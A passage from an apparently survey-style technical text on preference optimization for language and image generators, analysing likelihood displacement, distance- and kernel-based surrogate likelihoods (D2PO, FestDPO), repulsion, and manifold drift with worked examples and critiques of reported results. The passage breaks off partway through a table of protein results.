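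With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability was about 0.22 instead of 0.05. Yet at this setting, neither of the two models that Yang and colleagues tested scored higher with DPO-Shift than with DPO on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Across 16 settings, DPO-Shift beat DPO seven times with Llama 3 8B and three times with Qwen 2 7B. The best scores were 6.74 against 6.51 for Llama and 7.04 against 6.88 for Qwen, but picking the best of 16 settings makes the method look better than it is. Making the preferred responses more likely did not guarantee better answers. Changing $f$ in the other direction, to 1.05, soon made Llama produce unreadable text.

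**Reward calibration** adjusts the balance during training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that, when $\rho$ is positive, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise as long as

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. It narrows as the gradients become more alike. Their method rescales the two gradients so that $d_w/d_l$ equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had suggested essentially the same thing, dividing each gradient by its length.

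In the earlier numerical example, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3, and DPO's ratio of 1 is just below it. Calibration sets the ratio to 2, so the preferred response's log-probability rises by $0.57C$ instead of falling by $0.2C$, and the rejected response's falls by $1.13C$ instead of $2.8C$. The margin between them still grows, but more slowly.

Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer alone and smooth them over training steps. This increased training time from about 11 to 11.4 hours for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with adapters, and from 50 to 59 minutes for full fine-tuning of a small Pythia model.

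The largest improvement was on Mistral, where calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But without calibration, DPO scored only 22.7% on the science test ARC, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Another uncalibrated method, DDRO, had the same scores as DPO on three benchmarks. These runs seem to have broken down completely, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary displacement. SimPO was already at 36.4, and calibration barely changed it. On Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO's average rose by just 0.5 points. Calibration seems most useful as a low-overhead safeguard against unstable runs. There is also some evidence that it helps with chat, since a judge model preferred the answers of a calibrated 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to those of the DPO baseline 71% of the time.

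### When displacement is harmless

Sometimes the preferred response *should* lose probability. Under the best RLHF policy, a response gains probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, which lies between the average reward under the reference policy and the highest possible reward. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, raters prefer A to C, but the best unrestricted policy lowers A's probability from 0.33 to 0.24 because B is better than A. As $\beta$ gets smaller, the threshold approaches the highest reward, and more preferred responses should lose probability.

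Whether a fall in the probability of preferred responses is a bad sign therefore depends on where those responses came from. Yuan and colleagues expect their probability to rise when a much stronger model wrote them, or when they are human demonstrations of mathematics or code. If both the preferred and rejected responses came from a model still in training, it is unclear how the probability of either should change.

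Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03, but the tokens that gained included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a leading space, which give the same answer. Long responses leave more room for harmless substitutions, because the same content can be worded in many ways. DPO has often improved instruction following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement there may often be benign.

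The log-probabilities of the two compared responses are not enough to distinguish these cases, so one has to sample from the model before and after training to see what replaced the preferred response. A classifier can count refusals in those samples, but for open-ended answers, Razin and colleagues found it hard to say in general which kinds of response gain probability.

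## Replacing the likelihood with a distance to the model's output

DPO shifts probability between responses, but a deterministic generator puts all its probability on one output for a given prompt and sample of starting noise. Usually neither output in a preference pair is the one the generator would produce, so DPO would have to take the logarithm of zero for both. Averaging over all possible starting noise would give a proper distribution, but for an image generator, its density takes too much compute to evaluate throughout training.

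Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with D2PO, which trains the sampler of a diffusion model while keeping the network frozen. The sampler is a numerical solver that turns noise into an image in a few steps. Its trainable parameters are the noise levels at which it calls the network and the weight it gives to the prompt at each step. To address the problem, they invent a likelihood under which an image is more probable the closer it is to the sampler's output.

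### A DPO loss made of distances

Let $\mu$ be the image that the sampler produces from a given prompt and starting noise, and let $d$ be any distance between images. The surrogate likelihood of an image $y$ is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(y,\mu)}}{Z(\mu)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast probability falls with distance and $Z(\mu)$ makes the total equal one. Computing $Z(\mu)$ is hopeless for real images, but there is no need to. Both images in a pair share the same prompt and noise, so they share the same $\mu$ and the same $Z(\mu)$, which cancels:

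$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = -\alpha\,\big[d(y_w,\mu) - d(y_l,\mu)\big].$$

The reference sampler turns the same noise into its own image, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and the same formula gives its log-ratio. Putting both into the DPO loss and absorbing $\alpha$ into $\beta$ leaves $-\log\sigma(m)$ with

$$m = \beta\Big(\big[d(y_w,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - d(y_w,\mu)\big] - \big[d(y_l,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - d(y_l,\mu)\big]\Big).$$

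The first bracket measures how much closer the trained sampler's output is to the preferred image than the reference's output was. The second measures the same quantity for the rejected image. In metric learning terms, the sampler's output is the anchor. In Dai and Du's energy terms, the distance is the energy, so training can lower the preferred image's energy or raise the rejected image's only by moving the output.

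Scoring by distance is older than D2PO. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) measures how far a control policy is from a recorded segment of behavior by taking the average Euclidean distance between the actions the policy would choose and the actions in the segment.

A distance also restricts the preferences that a model can express. The implicit reward of an image $y$ is now $\beta[d(y,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - d(y,\mu)]$. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, this equals

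$$2\beta\,\langle y,\; \mu-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rangle + \text{constant},$$

which is a linear function of $y$. The reward keeps rising in whatever direction the output has moved. Suppose raters like medium brightness better than either a darker or a brighter image. A linear reward can't have its peak in the middle, so no choice of $\mu$ reproduces these preferences. This is misspecification again, in a very simple form.

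### A worked example on a line

Take the earlier example of single numbers, with the rejected output at 0 and the preferred output at 1, and let the reference produce 0.5 and $\beta = 1$. With squared distance the margin is

$$m = \big[0.25 - (1-\mu)^2\big] - \big[0.25 - \mu^2\big] = 2\mu - 1.$$

If all raters prefer 1, training pushes the output $\mu$ past 1 without limit, as with the Gaussian likelihood. If raters disagree, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(2\mu-1)$ equals the share who prefer 1. Unsquared distance corresponds to the Laplace likelihood. Its margin is also $2\mu-1$ when $\mu$ is between 0 and 1, but stays at 1 for every larger $\mu$.

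| Share of raters who prefer 1 | Best output, squared distance | Best output, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 73% | 1.00 | any value from 1 upward |
| 80% | 1.19 | any value from 1 upward |
| 95% | 1.97 | any value from 1 upward |
| 100% | none; the loss keeps falling | any value from 1 upward |

With squared distance, the more strongly raters agree on 1, the further past 1 the output that minimizes the loss lies, because the model can represent stronger agreement only by moving its output. Plain distance doesn't reward moving past 1, but its margin can't exceed 1, so it can't represent agreement above $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. It also gives outputs of 1 and 10 the same loss, so it doesn't pull an output of 10 back to 1.

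These numbers depend on $\beta$. With squared distance, the best output is $\tfrac12 + \ln(\text{odds})/(2\beta)$, so at $\beta = 10$ even 95% agreement puts it at 0.65, well short of the preferred output. With plain distance, a larger $\beta$ raises the highest agreement rate that an output can represent, and at $\beta = 1.39$ an output of exactly 1 represents 80% agreement. But when all the labels for a pair agree, as they must in a dataset with one label per pair, squared distance has no finite optimum for any value of $\beta$.

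The drift slows as the margin grows, because DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks. Under gradient descent with very small steps, going from 0.5 to 2 takes about 8 times as long as going from 0.5 to 1, and reaching 3 takes about 56 times as long. A short training run may therefore stop before the overshoot becomes visible.

Real outputs have many dimensions, and there the squared-distance margin becomes

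$$m = 2\beta\,\langle \mu-\mu_{\text{ref}},\; y_w-y_l\rangle.$$

With squared distance, the loss changes only when the model's output $\mu$ moves along the direction from the rejected output $y_l$ to the preferred output $y_w$, so it can't stop $\mu$ from drifting in directions that the pair doesn't distinguish. With unsquared distance, the triangle inequality limits $d(y_l,\mu) - d(y_w,\mu)$ to at most the distance between $y_l$ and $y_w$. The difference reaches this limit when $\mu$ is anywhere on the ray that starts at $y_w$ and points away from $y_l$.

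### How D2PO works in practice

D2PO adds the same noise to both images, passes them through the frozen diffusion network, and takes the squared Euclidean distance between the two noise predictions rather than between the pixels. Training draws the noise level at random, and the predictions depend mostly on composition when the noise is high and on texture when it is low. Because the distance is still squared, the margin is linear in the noise predictions and doesn't have the upper limit that an unsquared distance would impose.

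The pairs are built from the sampler's own outputs rather than from raters' choices. For a sampler with $N$ steps, the preferred image is what the same sampler produces with $2N$ steps from the same noise. The rejected image is a degraded copy of the sampler's current output, for instance a blurred one. Each training step rebuilds both images, and the reference is also updated regularly. The $2N$-step image is always preferred, which is the case that has no finite optimum on the line. The drift is presumably limited here because the target moves with the sampler and a few parameters per step can't change the output very much.

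Kim and colleagues justify the moving target with a bound. Doubling the number of steps cuts a second-order solver's error to about a quarter, so if the coarse image is a distance $L$ from the refined one, it is at most about $\tfrac43 L$ from the exact solution. Shrinking $L$ to zero would remove the error, whereas matching a fixed teacher leaves the teacher's error. The argument holds for a loss that minimizes $L$, but the preference loss doesn't. On the line, it keeps falling after the output has reached the preferred point and begun to move away.

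The experiments tested D2PO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30,000 captions. The table gives results for one solver, iPNDM. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. HPSv2 predicts human preferences between images, and higher is better. LPIPS is a common perceptual distance based on a vision network's features. The baselines, DMN, GITS and LD3, are earlier methods for choosing noise levels.

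| Steps | FID, D2PO | FID, D2PO with LPIPS as the distance | FID, best baseline | HPSv2, D2PO | HPSv2, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.69 | 17.88 | 17.60 | 0.2237 | 0.2191 |
| 5 | 13.38 | 14.59 | 13.59 | 0.2385 | 0.2346 |
| 6 | 13.54 | not tested | 12.33 | 0.2482 | 0.2382 |
| 7 | 12.71 | not tested | 11.89 | 0.2513 | 0.2434 |

D2PO's whole advantage over LD3 in FID at 4 and 5 steps comes from the choice of distance. With LPIPS in place of the noise-prediction distance, D2PO has a worse FID than LD3, which simply trains the sampler to match a teacher's images. Replacing the moving teacher with a fixed one raised FID less, to 16.91 at 4 steps and 13.70 at 5. Kim and colleagues did not report a version with unsquared distance, so the experiment compares feature spaces but doesn't show whether squaring matters.

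At 6 steps, D2PO's FID is worse than the best baseline's with all three solvers that Kim and colleagues tried, and at 7 steps it is worse than all three baselines'. They interpret this as a familiar tradeoff between quality and diversity, but overshoot could also explain it. Even if the sampler matched its own refined output perfectly, the rejected image would still be a blurred copy, and the loss would still reward moving away from blur, towards exaggerated detail. One of their controls counts against overshoot. When they gave LD3 a comparable training budget and a stronger teacher, its FID at 7 steps also got worse, from 12.41 to 13.15, while its HPSv2 score improved. LD3 has no rejected images, so something other than repulsion can produce the same pattern.

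In a blind study with 30 prompts at 7 steps, viewers gave D2PO 60% of the votes, LD3 28% and GITS 12%. So the constructed preferences led to results that viewers preferred, at least for this model. This doesn't show that the distance agrees with raters in general, which requires a separate test.

### Gaussian policies and repulsion

The overshoot on the line is not peculiar to D2PO, since a Gaussian log-likelihood is also a squared distance. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse what happens when a policy trains repeatedly on recorded actions, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. Let $m_+$ be the average of the positive actions and $m_-$ the average of the negative ones, each weighted by strength, and let $\rho$ be the total negative weight divided by the total positive weight. For a Gaussian with fixed variance and $\rho < 1$, the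 mean settles at

$$m^* = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-).$$

With a positive action at 1 and a negative one at 0, the mean settles at 2 when $\rho = 0.5$ and at 10 when $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 1$ it keeps drifting, and above 1 it diverges. A DPO pair pushes on its two responses with equal strength, which corresponds to $\rho = 1$. Opposing labels can restore an equilibrium, as in the 80% and 95% rows of the first table.

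In a Gaussian policy, the push from a negative action grows with its distance from the mean, so each step away makes the next push stronger. This doesn't happen in a language model, because its softmax over tokens limits the size of the push on the rejected token's logit. The token's probability can still fall towards zero.

Huo and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulated task with a Gaussian policy. Removing the negative updates from distant actions prevented collapse, while removing those from nearby actions made little difference. Moderate repulsion raised reward in new situations above what positive examples alone achieved. However, they had placed the best action beyond the positive examples, so this result shows only that overshoot can help. A rater's favourite image may also lie outside the dataset, but we can't tell how far outside from a comparison of two images.

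Their remedy, called DRPO, leaves a negative update alone while the action is near and shrinks it exponentially once the action's squared distance $D$ from the mean passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$\omega(D) = \exp\big(-\lambda\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)/c\big).$$

On the line, with $\lambda = \tau = c = 1$ and equal weights, the output then settles at about 1.47 instead of drifting forever. DRPO's total score over nine standard datasets of simulated locomotion was 698.8, almost the same as the 698.5 published for CQL, an older method. The analysis and controlled experiments therefore support tapering more strongly than the benchmark results do.

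### Rising error on preferred images

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images, as an earlier example showed. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The margin widened during training, but the error on preferred images also rose, and the samples developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

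Their fix multiplies the gradient from the rejected image by a factor $\lambda$. If $\nabla L_w$ and $\nabla L_l$ are the gradients of the two denoising errors, a small step does not increase the error on the preferred image as long as

$$\lambda \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\nabla L_w\rVert^2}{\langle\nabla L_w,\,\nabla L_l\rangle}$$

whenever the inner product is positive. If it is zero or negative, any $\lambda$ is safe. This is the condition for gradient entanglement, with denoising errors in place of log-probabilities. Computing full gradients for every pair would be slow, so Diffusion-SDPO uses the two error vectors at the network's output instead. It then multiplies the bound by $1-s$ as a safety factor and never lets $\lambda$ exceed 1. One training step took 184 seconds, compared with 183 for Diffusion-DPO and 314 with full gradients.

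The line example shows why the rule is attractive. Below 1, moving towards the preferred output also moves away from the rejected one, so $\lambda = 1$ and training proceeds as usual. Just above 1, the two goals conflict, and the bound on $\lambda$ drops to $(\mu-1)/\mu$. With any positive $s$, the remaining force pulls the output back to 1.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's score on ImageReward, a learned preference model, from 0.17 to 0.62, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images alone scored 0.66. Fu and colleagues set $s = 0.9$ there, which limits the rejected gradient to at most a tenth of its safe strength whenever it conflicts with the preferred gradient. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the method more like supervised fine-tuning. Results on the larger SDXL model are better evidence that rejected images are useful. Supervised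 fine-tuning lowered that model's ImageReward score from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02 and the safeguarded version raised it to 1.03. All these scores come from automatic judges. The safeguard's guarantee holds only for steps small enough that the first-order approximation is accurate.

### Manifold drift

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. A common idealization treats that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) says that a fine-tuned flow model has drifted if it can produce outputs off the surface of the reference model's outputs.

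The ideal DPO policy could never do this, because it only reweights the reference policy's outputs, and an output that the reference can't produce keeps probability zero. Training a flow model instead changes the velocities that carry noise to images, and the squared-error loss doesn't force the endpoints to stay on the surface.

Han and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small training step takes an endpoint off the surface whenever the step's direction has a nonzero component perpendicular to the surface. Suppose realistic outputs lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with the preferred output at $(1,0)$ and the rejected one at $(0,1)$. Under squared distance, a model that already produces the preferred output still gets a push in the direction $(1,-1)$, which has a component $(1,0)$ pointing straight out of the circle. The theorem applies to any loss but doesn't cover how far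 the output moves, so it shows only that Flow-DPO can drift off the surface.

Their toy experiment shows how bad the drift can be. The reference model generates points on a curved surface in three dimensions, and raters prefer points on two bumps in that surface. In the first column of numbers, points above or below the bumps count as preferred, even if they have left the surface.

| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface |
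|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred points only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Flow-DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| Flow-DPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| Flow-DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| Flow-DPO, β = 1, plus fine-tuning on preferred points | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Diffusion-SDPO, β = 1 | 66.1% | 21.6% |
| Diffusion-SDPO, β = 100 | 42.2% | 91.3% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

None of the values of $\beta$ gave Flow-DPO both preference and realism. At $\beta = 1$, it would have scored well on a metric that covered only the preferred regions. Diffusion-SDPO reduced the drift but did not prevent it, possibly because its rule leaves the push from a rejected point at full strength whenever the two error vectors don't align.

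ThermoDPO, the remedy from the same paper, adds a third term inside the logarithm of the loss. Let $\ell_w$ be the velocity error on the preferred image, and let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the changes in error on the two images since the reference. The weighted version of the loss is

$$\tau\log\left(1 + e^{(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)/\tau} + e^{(1-t)^2\,\ell_w/\tau}\right).$$

Without the last term, this is Flow-DPO with $\beta = 1/\tau$, up to scale. The last term depends only on the preferred image, so the model can't reduce it by getting worse at the rejected one. The factor $(1-t)^2$ makes it strongest near the end of generation, where $t$ approaches 0. A simpler penalty has a similar effect on the line. Adding $(\mu-1)^2$ to the DPO loss for unanimous raters moves the best output from infinity to 1.20, and multiplying that penalty by five moves it to 1.05.

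Han and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for accurate text in images. At the standard guidance setting, Flow-DPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered HPSv3, a measure of overall quality, from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO raised both scores, to 0.87 and 9.46. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone reached only 0.74 for text, but it had the best HPSv3 score, 9.59, and the best scores on the other two measures that training didn't target. As with Diffusion-SDPO, supervised fine-tuning is the baseline that preference methods need to beat, and the rejected images mainly helped with rendering text, the skill the pairs were chosen for.

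### Changing the metric instead of adding an anchor

Squared Euclidean error treats an error in any direction as equally serious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, blame this for the drift, because errors perpendicular to the surface of realistic images do more harm than errors along it. Their method, APO, replaces the squared length of a noise-prediction error $\delta$ with

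$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert J^\top\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the reference network, the matrix that describes how its prediction responds to small changes in the noisy image. Predictions change fastest when the image moves off the surface, so the extra term gives those directions more weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives Diffusion-DPO. APO estimates the term by running the reference network once more on a slightly perturbed image, which avoids computing $J$ itself.

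In a toy test, the reference model generated points on a circle embedded in 32 dimensions, and points on the right half were preferred. Diffusion-DPO and two related methods moved the generated points towards the right but scattered many off the circle, while APO kept them close to it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, APO won 63% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO, averaged over four automatic measures. In a study on SDXL, 40 participants preferred APO's images for realism 78% of the time. APO also converged in fewer steps, which cut training time by about half.

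The geometric argument explains only part of this. APO applies the new metric to both images, and the loss rewards larger errors on the rejected image. Giving more weight to perpendicular directions therefore discourages harmful errors on preferred images and encourages them on rejected ones. The experiments suggest that the first effect is stronger in practice, but the derivation does not guarantee this.

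### What metric learning found about distances

Metric learning researchers have been comparing squared with plain distance for longer. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017) reports that squared distance made training more prone to collapse, but only in a remark about early experiments, without a side-by-side comparison. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) found plain distance more stable for training classifiers. It also points out that a classifier based on squared distances is equivalent to a linear model. The D2PO margin is linear in the output for the same reason.

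Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, did make the comparison. In a triplet loss with squared distances, the push on a negative item is proportional to its distance from the anchor, so a negative that is wrongly very close gets almost no push. The pull on distant positives is strong, and everything can end up at a single point. With plain distance, every push and pull has the same strength. They measured how often the nearest item to a product photograph showed the same product:

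| How training chose negative items | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest one that is farther away than the positive | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| Evenly across all distances | 53.4% | 54.5% |

Plain distance was better with one way of choosing negatives and worse with the other, and the choice of negatives mattered more than the choice of distance.

The explanation for collapse doesn't apply to D2PO, where the compared images are fixed while training updates the output. Under squared distance, the forces on the output from the two images add up to $2(y_w-y_l)$ wherever the output is, so the total force doesn't vanish near the rejected image or at the preferred one. A pair of images ten times as far apart also starts with ten times the force. Under plain distance, each image contributes a force of length 1, so very different pairs don't dominate training in this way.

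A third option is to scale every embedding to length 1 before measuring. The squared distance between two such vectors is twice their cosine distance, as *Forest-Guided Semantic Transport for Label-Supervised Manifold Alignment* (2026) proves, and can't exceed 4. This limits the overshoot but doesn't remove it. In the earlier unit-circle example, the preferred output was east, the rejected one was north, and the overshoot ended at south-east. If the reference points north-east and $\beta = 1$, an output at the preferred point has a margin of 2, which represents 88% agreement. An output at south-east has a margin of 2.83, which represents 94%, the highest agreement possible on the circle. A related problem occurs in metric learning, where a triplet loss with a target margin above the largest possible distance always has nonzero gradients and never converges, according to *A Fair Classifier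 Embracing Triplet Collapse* (2023).

Normalizing also made training easier to tune in *CosMAP* (2026), a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Euclidean distance needed more careful settings there than cosine similarity did. But normalizing discards length. A gradient through cosine similarity acts only on a vector's direction, while one through an inner product can also change its length (*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, 2026). *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls every choice of distance "a *commitment to a* geometry", and that geometry can be wrong for the preferences being learned. For example, if the vectors are raw pixel values with black at zero, halving an image's brightness leaves its direction unchanged, so a model trained on them with cosine distance could not learn that raters prefer the brighter version.

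## Replacing the likelihood with a kernel

A distance compares a response with one output of the model. A generator that turns noise into images in one or a few steps can quickly make many outputs for the same prompt, and a kernel can combine their distances from the response into a single score. Researchers have also applied kernels to embeddings of the compared responses, and have used similarity as the policy. If any such term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, its gradient is zero, and it can affect training only by changing the weight of other terms.

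### A Gaussian kernel on the line

Take again the example of single numbers, with the preferred output at 1, the rejected output at 0 and the reference at 0.5. Suppose the reward of an output $y$ is its Gaussian kernel similarity to the model's output $\mu$, with no logarithm. The margin is then $\beta$ times

$$S(\mu) = e^{-(1-\mu)^2/2h^2} - e^{-\mu^2/2h^2},$$

because the reference contributes zero by symmetry. The slope of $S$ is the force on the output:

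| Bandwidth $h$ | Best output | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.43 | −0.0000000000002 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.88 | −0.0013 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 0.24 | −0.080 |

Unlike squared distance, the kernel has a finite best output here at every bandwidth, and when the kernel is narrow, that output is close to the preferred one. But the kernel's gradients vanish far from the data, so with a bandwidth of 0.5, an output that starts at 5 will effectively never move.

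An output can also move away from both the preferred and the rejected outputs if it starts on the far side of the rejected one. With $h = 1$, this happens below −0.54, where the score is lowest, because past that point the push from the rejected output is stronger than the pull from the preferred one.

Taking the logarithm of the kernel removes all of this. The difference in log-kernels is $(2\mu-1)/2h^2$, the squared-distance margin scaled by $1/2h^2$. So with a single output, a Gaussian kernel adds something beyond squared distance only if we don't take the logarithm. With several outputs, the logarithm of their average kernel is no longer a simple distance.

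### Estimating the likelihood from samples

*FestDPO* (the name is short for few-step DPO) keeps the DPO loss and estimates each likelihood in it from samples. For each pair, training does the following:

1. Draw $N$ samples of noise and pass each through both the trainable generator and the frozen reference.
2. Embed the resulting images and the two compared images with a pretrained encoder $\phi$.
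3. Estimate the density at each compared image $y$ as the average kernel similarity to the generator's samples $y_i$, and do the same for the reference.
4. Put the four estimates into the DPO loss and update the generator by backpropagating through its samples.

The density estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_h\big(\phi(y),\phi(y_i)\big),$$

where $k_h$ is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The estimate depends on the trained parameters because the generator produces the $y_i$. Using the same noise for both generators makes the margin exactly zero at the start of training, and it probably reduces variance later on, as shared masks did for LLaDA.

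Differentiating the logarithm of the estimate shows what a preferred image does to the samples. It pulls on the embedding of sample $i$ with a force of

$$\frac{w_i}{h^2}\,\big(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_i)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{k_h(\phi(y_w),\phi(y_i))}{\sum_j k_h(\phi(y_w),\phi(y_j))}.$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to one no matter how far away the samples are, so the pull doesn't vanish as it did in the table. A rejected image pushes in the same way.

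The bandwidth $h$ determines how the samples share the force. Suppose the generator produces 0.4 and 0.6, and the preferred output is 1. The sample at 0.6 gets more than 99.99% of the weight when $h = 0.1$, but only 52% when $h = 1$.

At either extreme, the estimate turns back into a squared distance. With a very narrow kernel, the log-density at an image depends only on the squared distance to the nearest sample. With a very wide one, every sample gets equal weight, and the margin becomes

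$$m \approx \frac{\beta}{h^2}\,\big\langle \bar e-\bar e_{\text{ref}},\; \phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $\bar e$ and $\bar e_{\text{ref}}$ are the average embeddings of the two sets of samples. This is the linear margin from squared distance again, with the average sample as the anchor, so it ignores how varied the samples are.

In both limits, $\beta$ and $h$ matter only through $\beta/h^2$, so halving the bandwidth has the same effect as quadrupling $\beta$. *FestDPO*'s two protein experiments both have $\beta/h^2 = 8{,}000$, although one uses $\beta = 2000$ and $h = 0.5$ and the other uses $\beta = 20$ and $h = 0.05$. This could be a coincidence, since the experiments had different goals, but we would expect it if both were close to one of these limits.

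### How many samples the theory needs

*FestDPO* proves two consistency results. The first is that its loss converges to the true DPO loss as $N$ grows, provided that

$$h \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad N h^d \to \infty,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the space. The true densities must also be continuous and positive at the compared outputs, and rare extreme losses must not dominate the average. The quantity $N h^d$ is roughly proportional to the number of samples that land within a bandwidth of a given point, so the condition says that the kernel must narrow slowly enough to keep catching more samples.

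The second result is that the parameters that minimize the FestDPO loss converge to those that minimize the DPO loss. It requires the first convergence to hold uniformly over all parameter settings, and the DPO loss to have a single, well-separated minimum. A neural network's loss rarely has such a minimum, because reordering the units in a layer gives different parameters that compute the same function.

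A one-dimensional test supports the theory. The reference distribution was a mixture of two Gaussians, and the reward favoured points near 0.5. The preference data were 100,000 pairs of samples, labelled using the Bradley–Terry model. Four kinds of few-step generator all came close to the ideal DPO distribution, with a KL divergence of about 0.003, and kept both peaks. Each density estimate used 2,048 samples, or 8,192 for one of the generators. Even at the narrowest bandwidths, $Nh$ was at least 41.

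The image experiments used 12 samples per prompt, and the protein experiments used 64 in a 128-dimensional feature space. For the proteins, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives $N h^d = 64 \times 0.5^{128}$, or about $2\times10^{-37}$. Raising this to 41 would take around $10^{40}$ samples. The exact figure depends on the scale of the features, and the proteins may vary in far fewer than 128 directions, but 64 samples would still be too few under any plausible correction.

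So the consistency results don't explain why FestDPO works on images and proteins, if it does. FestDPO may be better described as pulling the generator's nearest samples towards preferred outputs and pushing them away from rejected ones, as a distance-based loss would. A run with $N = 1$ would use exactly a squared-distance loss in the encoder's space. Comparing it with $N = 12$ would show how much the density estimate contributes, but the published ablation starts at $N = 8$.

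Even with unlimited samples, FestDPO would differ from DPO in two ways. At a fixed bandwidth, its estimate converges to a blurred version of the density, which loses detail finer than the kernel. The estimate is also a density over embeddings rather than images, so FestDPO gives two images with the same embedding the same reward, even if raters prefer one of them.

### Results on images and proteins

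For images, *FestDPO* fine-tuned two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-DMD2, on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of about 850,000 comparisons by users of an image-generation website. The ablations on SDXL-Turbo used prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark and PickScore, a learned model of human preferences:

| Setting | PickScore |
|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo before training | 22.83 |
| 8 samples, Latent-MAE encoder | 23.06 |
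| 12 samples, Latent-MAE encoder (default) | 23.13 |
| 24 samples, Latent-MAE encoder | 23.14 |
| 12 samples, CLIP encoder | 23.17 |
| 12 samples, DINOv2 encoder | 23.07 |

*FestDPO* describes the method as robust to both the number of samples and the choice of encoder. The results support this for the number of samples, since doubling it from 12 to 24 barely changed the score. But scores differed by up to 0.10 between encoders, a sizable fraction of the total improvement of 0.24 to 0.34. All three encoders were strong pretrained models, so the test gives little evidence of how a poor one would perform. The paper reports no comparable ablation of the bandwidth, which the experimenters tuned separately for each base model.

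With the default settings, FestDPO's images had a higher PickScore than the base model's in 68% to 82% of comparisons for SDXL-Turbo and 87% to 91% for SDXL-DMD2, depending on the prompts. Its main competitor, PSO, uses denoising errors much as Diffusion-DPO does. PSO had lower win rates, but for SDXL-Turbo its average PickScore on the HPSv2 prompts was 23.22, compared with 23.18 for FestDPO.

Fifteen people also rated images from SDXL-Turbo and its fine-tuned versions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model made each one. FestDPO scored 4.20 for matching the prompt and 3.86 for aesthetics. The base model scored 3.68 and 3.15, and PSO scored 3.77 and 3.29. Every rater gave FestDPO the highest average on both questions. However, the raters were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers, and they rated images for only 80 prompts. Their aesthetics ratings also improved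 much more than the automatic aesthetic score, which rose only from 6.09 to 6.14 on the HPSv2 prompts.

The protein experiments are a useful test because distances between raw protein coordinates are nearly meaningless. Rotating a protein changes its coordinates but not its structure. *FestDPO* therefore measured similarity with the encoder of ProteinMPNN, a network that designs amino-acid sequences for a given protein backbone. The encoder's features don't change when the backbone rotates or moves.

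A program generated the preferences by scoring 8,192 backbones from the base model and forming 8,000 pairs. In one experiment, the preferred backbone in each pair was the one with more β-sheet, a common folded structure. In the other, it was the one that an amino-acid sequence could more plausibly fold into. For this comparison, ProteinMPNN designed a sequence for each backbone, a second network predicted how that sequence would fold, and the score was the distance in ångströms between the predicted and original backbones.

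| Model | Share of β-sheet (higher is better) | Folding error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.3% | 9.30 Å |
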